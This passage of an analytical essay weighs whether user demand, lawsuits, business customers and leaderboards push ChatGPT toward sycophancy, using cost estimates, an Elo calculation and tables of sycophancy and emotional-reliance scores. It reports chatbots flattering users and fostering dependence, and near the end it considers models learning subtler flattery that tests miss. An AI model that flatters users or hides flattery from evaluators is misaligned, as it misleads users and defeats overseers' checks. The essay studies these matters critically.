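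Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, cites the Journal's reporting that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy.

That conclusion is his own reading of the memo. User signals include much more than approval. People also rephrase questions that a chatbot has misunderstood, or switch to another model after a bad answer, and a company could use these signals to make its chatbot more accurate. User signals become dangerous if the company gives too much weight to the ones that flattery can improve, the mistake OpenAI had admitted seven months earlier.

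The company promised to fix this by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but whether that works depends on how it measures satisfaction. If it counts return visits over several months, flattering models could still score higher. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept finding the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding than the others. Asking users later what they did with the advice and how it turned out would be a better measure, but it is slower and more expensive than counting visits.

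OpenAI's models did not become steadily warmer in the months after the memo. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational near the end of the eight weeks, but reduced its warmth again within three weeks. If commercial pressure led to the first change, something outweighed that pressure by the second.

### Cancellations and leaderboards

Protesters tried to make GPT-4o's removal costly by threatening to cancel their subscriptions. Some posted screenshots of their cancellations, but these don't show how many people left. The amount of money at stake can be roughly estimated.

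ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. If all 23,930 people who signed the main petition had been subscribers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $5.7 million a year. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), citing TIME, put the company's annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, so the loss would have been roughly 0.01%. Even if GPT-4o had 800,000 daily users, the high press estimate, and all of them had cancelled, the loss would have been $192 million a year, or about 0.5%. Both percentages would have been higher in February, when OpenAI was probably earning less.

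The protesters therefore had little financial leverage by the time OpenAI retired the model. The target of 5% more daily users concerned many more people. For a hypothetical daily audience of 400 million, it would mean adding 20 million. If user demand makes ChatGPT more flattering, it probably does so mainly through that larger group, most of whom aren't attached to any particular model.

Public leaderboards give companies another reason to please people quickly. LM Arena shows users two models' answers to the same prompt, asks them to pick the better one, and turns the choices into a score for each model. Leaderboards of this kind often use a scale borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two scores, d, predicts how often the higher-scoring model will win:

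chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Surge AI's evaluators preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 by 48% to 43% in conversations where personality matters. Excluding the undecided, GPT-4o won about 53% of the time, a gap of about 19 Elo points. A model close behind its rivals could therefore gain a place or two on a leaderboard from a more likeable manner alone. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because many people test models on code or mathematics, where manner matters less.

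Leaderboard voters, like users who give a thumbs-up, judge an answer as soon as they have read it, so a company that wants to top the leaderboard has an incentive to produce answers that make a good first impression.

### Pressures in the other direction

Lawsuits discourage the worst kind of validation. By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was coordinating 33 cases against OpenAI, some of them over GPT-4o. PolitiFact reported that in one of the early suits, relatives of Zane Shamblin, a Texas student, say his chats about recipes and coursework turned into intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Their claims remain unproven, but defending such cases is expensive and damaging whatever the result.

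Some states have banned apps and services from using chatbots to offer mental health treatment or make therapeutic decisions, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

These pressures concern people in crisis, emotional dependence and unlicensed therapy, so they give a company little reason to stop its chatbot from overpraising a business plan or siding with one person in a quarrel. OpenAI's safety work has concentrated on the same dangers. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company said it would test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

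Business customers may do more to discourage everyday flattery, because a developer loses time and money when a chatbot agrees that faulty code is correct. OpenAI has strong reasons to win these customers, because Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026, helped by its coding tool Claude Code. Calcalist, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call and to regain the lead among developers and companies. Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI was behind where it wanted to be.

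None of these reports mentions sycophancy, so the claim that business customers make ChatGPT more candid is only an inference. OpenAI can also offer a plain model to developers and a friendlier one to everybody else, which the tone settings already partly allow.

Reputation also matters, mainly when the flattery is obvious. OpenAI had published a rule that its assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", which Fortune quoted against the company during the April episode. Public mockery led OpenAI to withdraw a version within four days of starting its release, although that version had done well in its user tests. This is the clearest case of the company giving up something users had seemed to like. Milder flattery would probably not have caused the same reaction.

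GPT-4o's retirement is limited evidence of OpenAI's independence from user demand. It shows that a determined group of users could not dictate the company's decisions. But by OpenAI's count very few users still chose the model, so its retirement doesn't show whether OpenAI would remove a flattering habit that most of its users enjoyed.

### Sycophancy scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6

If demand were steadily making ChatGPT more sycophantic, tests of successive models should show it. The table combines results from OpenAI's safety reports, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for its most capable model, and from two commentaries on those reports, *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* and thezvi's *GPT 5.5*.

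| Model | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy on fixed test messages (lower is better) | 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy in answers to real users | 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users, 75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Emotional reliance | 97% of answers as intended, against 50% for the August version |
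| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Emotional reliance and mental health | Worse than its predecessor |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | No improvement |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | The same subjects, in simulated conversations | Largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same subjects, in simulated conversations | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

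Sycophancy fell sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5. After that, OpenAI's results on emotional reliance improved greatly, worsened slightly with GPT-5.1, stayed roughly level into the spring of 2026 and improved again with GPT-6 Astra. Nothing in the table suggests a return to GPT-4o's behaviour.

The slip in November 2025 is the result that best fits the worry about user demand, because it came with the release that OpenAI had deliberately made warmer after users complained. According to the commentary on GPT-5.1, the slip was much smaller than the changes OpenAI had made to GPT-5 between August and October. A single release can't show whether the warmer tone caused the slip, since OpenAI changed other things at the same time.

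Only the first two rows measure sycophancy. OpenAI describes the emotional reliance test as covering answers related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. An answer that opens with "Great start!" before discussing a hopeless business plan could pass that test. A chatbot that told a lonely man it was the only one who understood him should fail, even if it never praised him or agreed with anything false. The scores for these tests also depend on whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, as thezvi points out, so they would miss a gradual increase in mild flattery. In the chat-safety and mental health sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI does not repeat the sycophancy score it published with GPT-5.

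OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards, including those for emotional reliance, because it changes its policies, test cases and grading over time. Its older tests scored only the final answer in a conversation. In the newer ones, another model plays the user and responds to the chatbot, and OpenAI scores every answer. If a chatbot wrote ten answers and only the seventh encouraged dependence, the newer method would give it 90%, while the older one would have passed it.

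OpenAI also builds these tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail one conversation in ten, independently. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the newer one would pass about 90%, even though it is no better overall. OpenAI drew on more than one model's failures, so the real effect is probably smaller.

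Small losses can also add up unnoticed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Chance could explain the difference, but a real decline is also possible. If four releases in a row each scored one point lower than the previous model, each drop might look harmless, but the total loss would be four points. Comparing each new model with the October 2025 version of GPT-5 on the same test would reveal such a decline.

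The results for GPT-6 Astra may have little bearing on what most people experience, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and free users were still getting GPT-5.6 Luna in November 2026.

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, is limited evidence of whether GPT-5 became less reliable as its tone changed. The GPT-5 system card and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* report the results.

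| Fast model in ChatGPT | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 at launch, 7 August 2025 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 after the friendlier update, 15 August | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 after the safety update, 3 October | 0.44 | 0.52 |

If OpenAI ran the test the same way each time, GPT-5 had lost its small advantage over GPT-4o on these questions within two months. This drop is consistent with the finding that warmth training makes models less accurate, but the larger part of it came with the October update, which was about safety in sensitive conversations. The test also has no users who state a mistaken belief, so it can't show whether the model had become more willing to agree with such users.

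Among outside researchers, Surge AI and Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with GPT-5, while Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models with a different method. Because the methods differ, the results can't show whether ChatGPT became more or less sycophantic in between.

Lower scores may also hide a shift to subtler flattery. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that people who flatter too openly learn to do it less noticeably, and that a model trained against obvious sycophancy might do the same. On this view, the fall at GPT-5's launch was a real improvement, but continuing to penalise each visible form could eventually leave a kind that is harder to detect. There is no direct evidence that this has happened to ChatGPT. Sun and Wang's experiment suggests it would be hard to notice, because people found a chatbot's agreement more authentic when it came without compliments.
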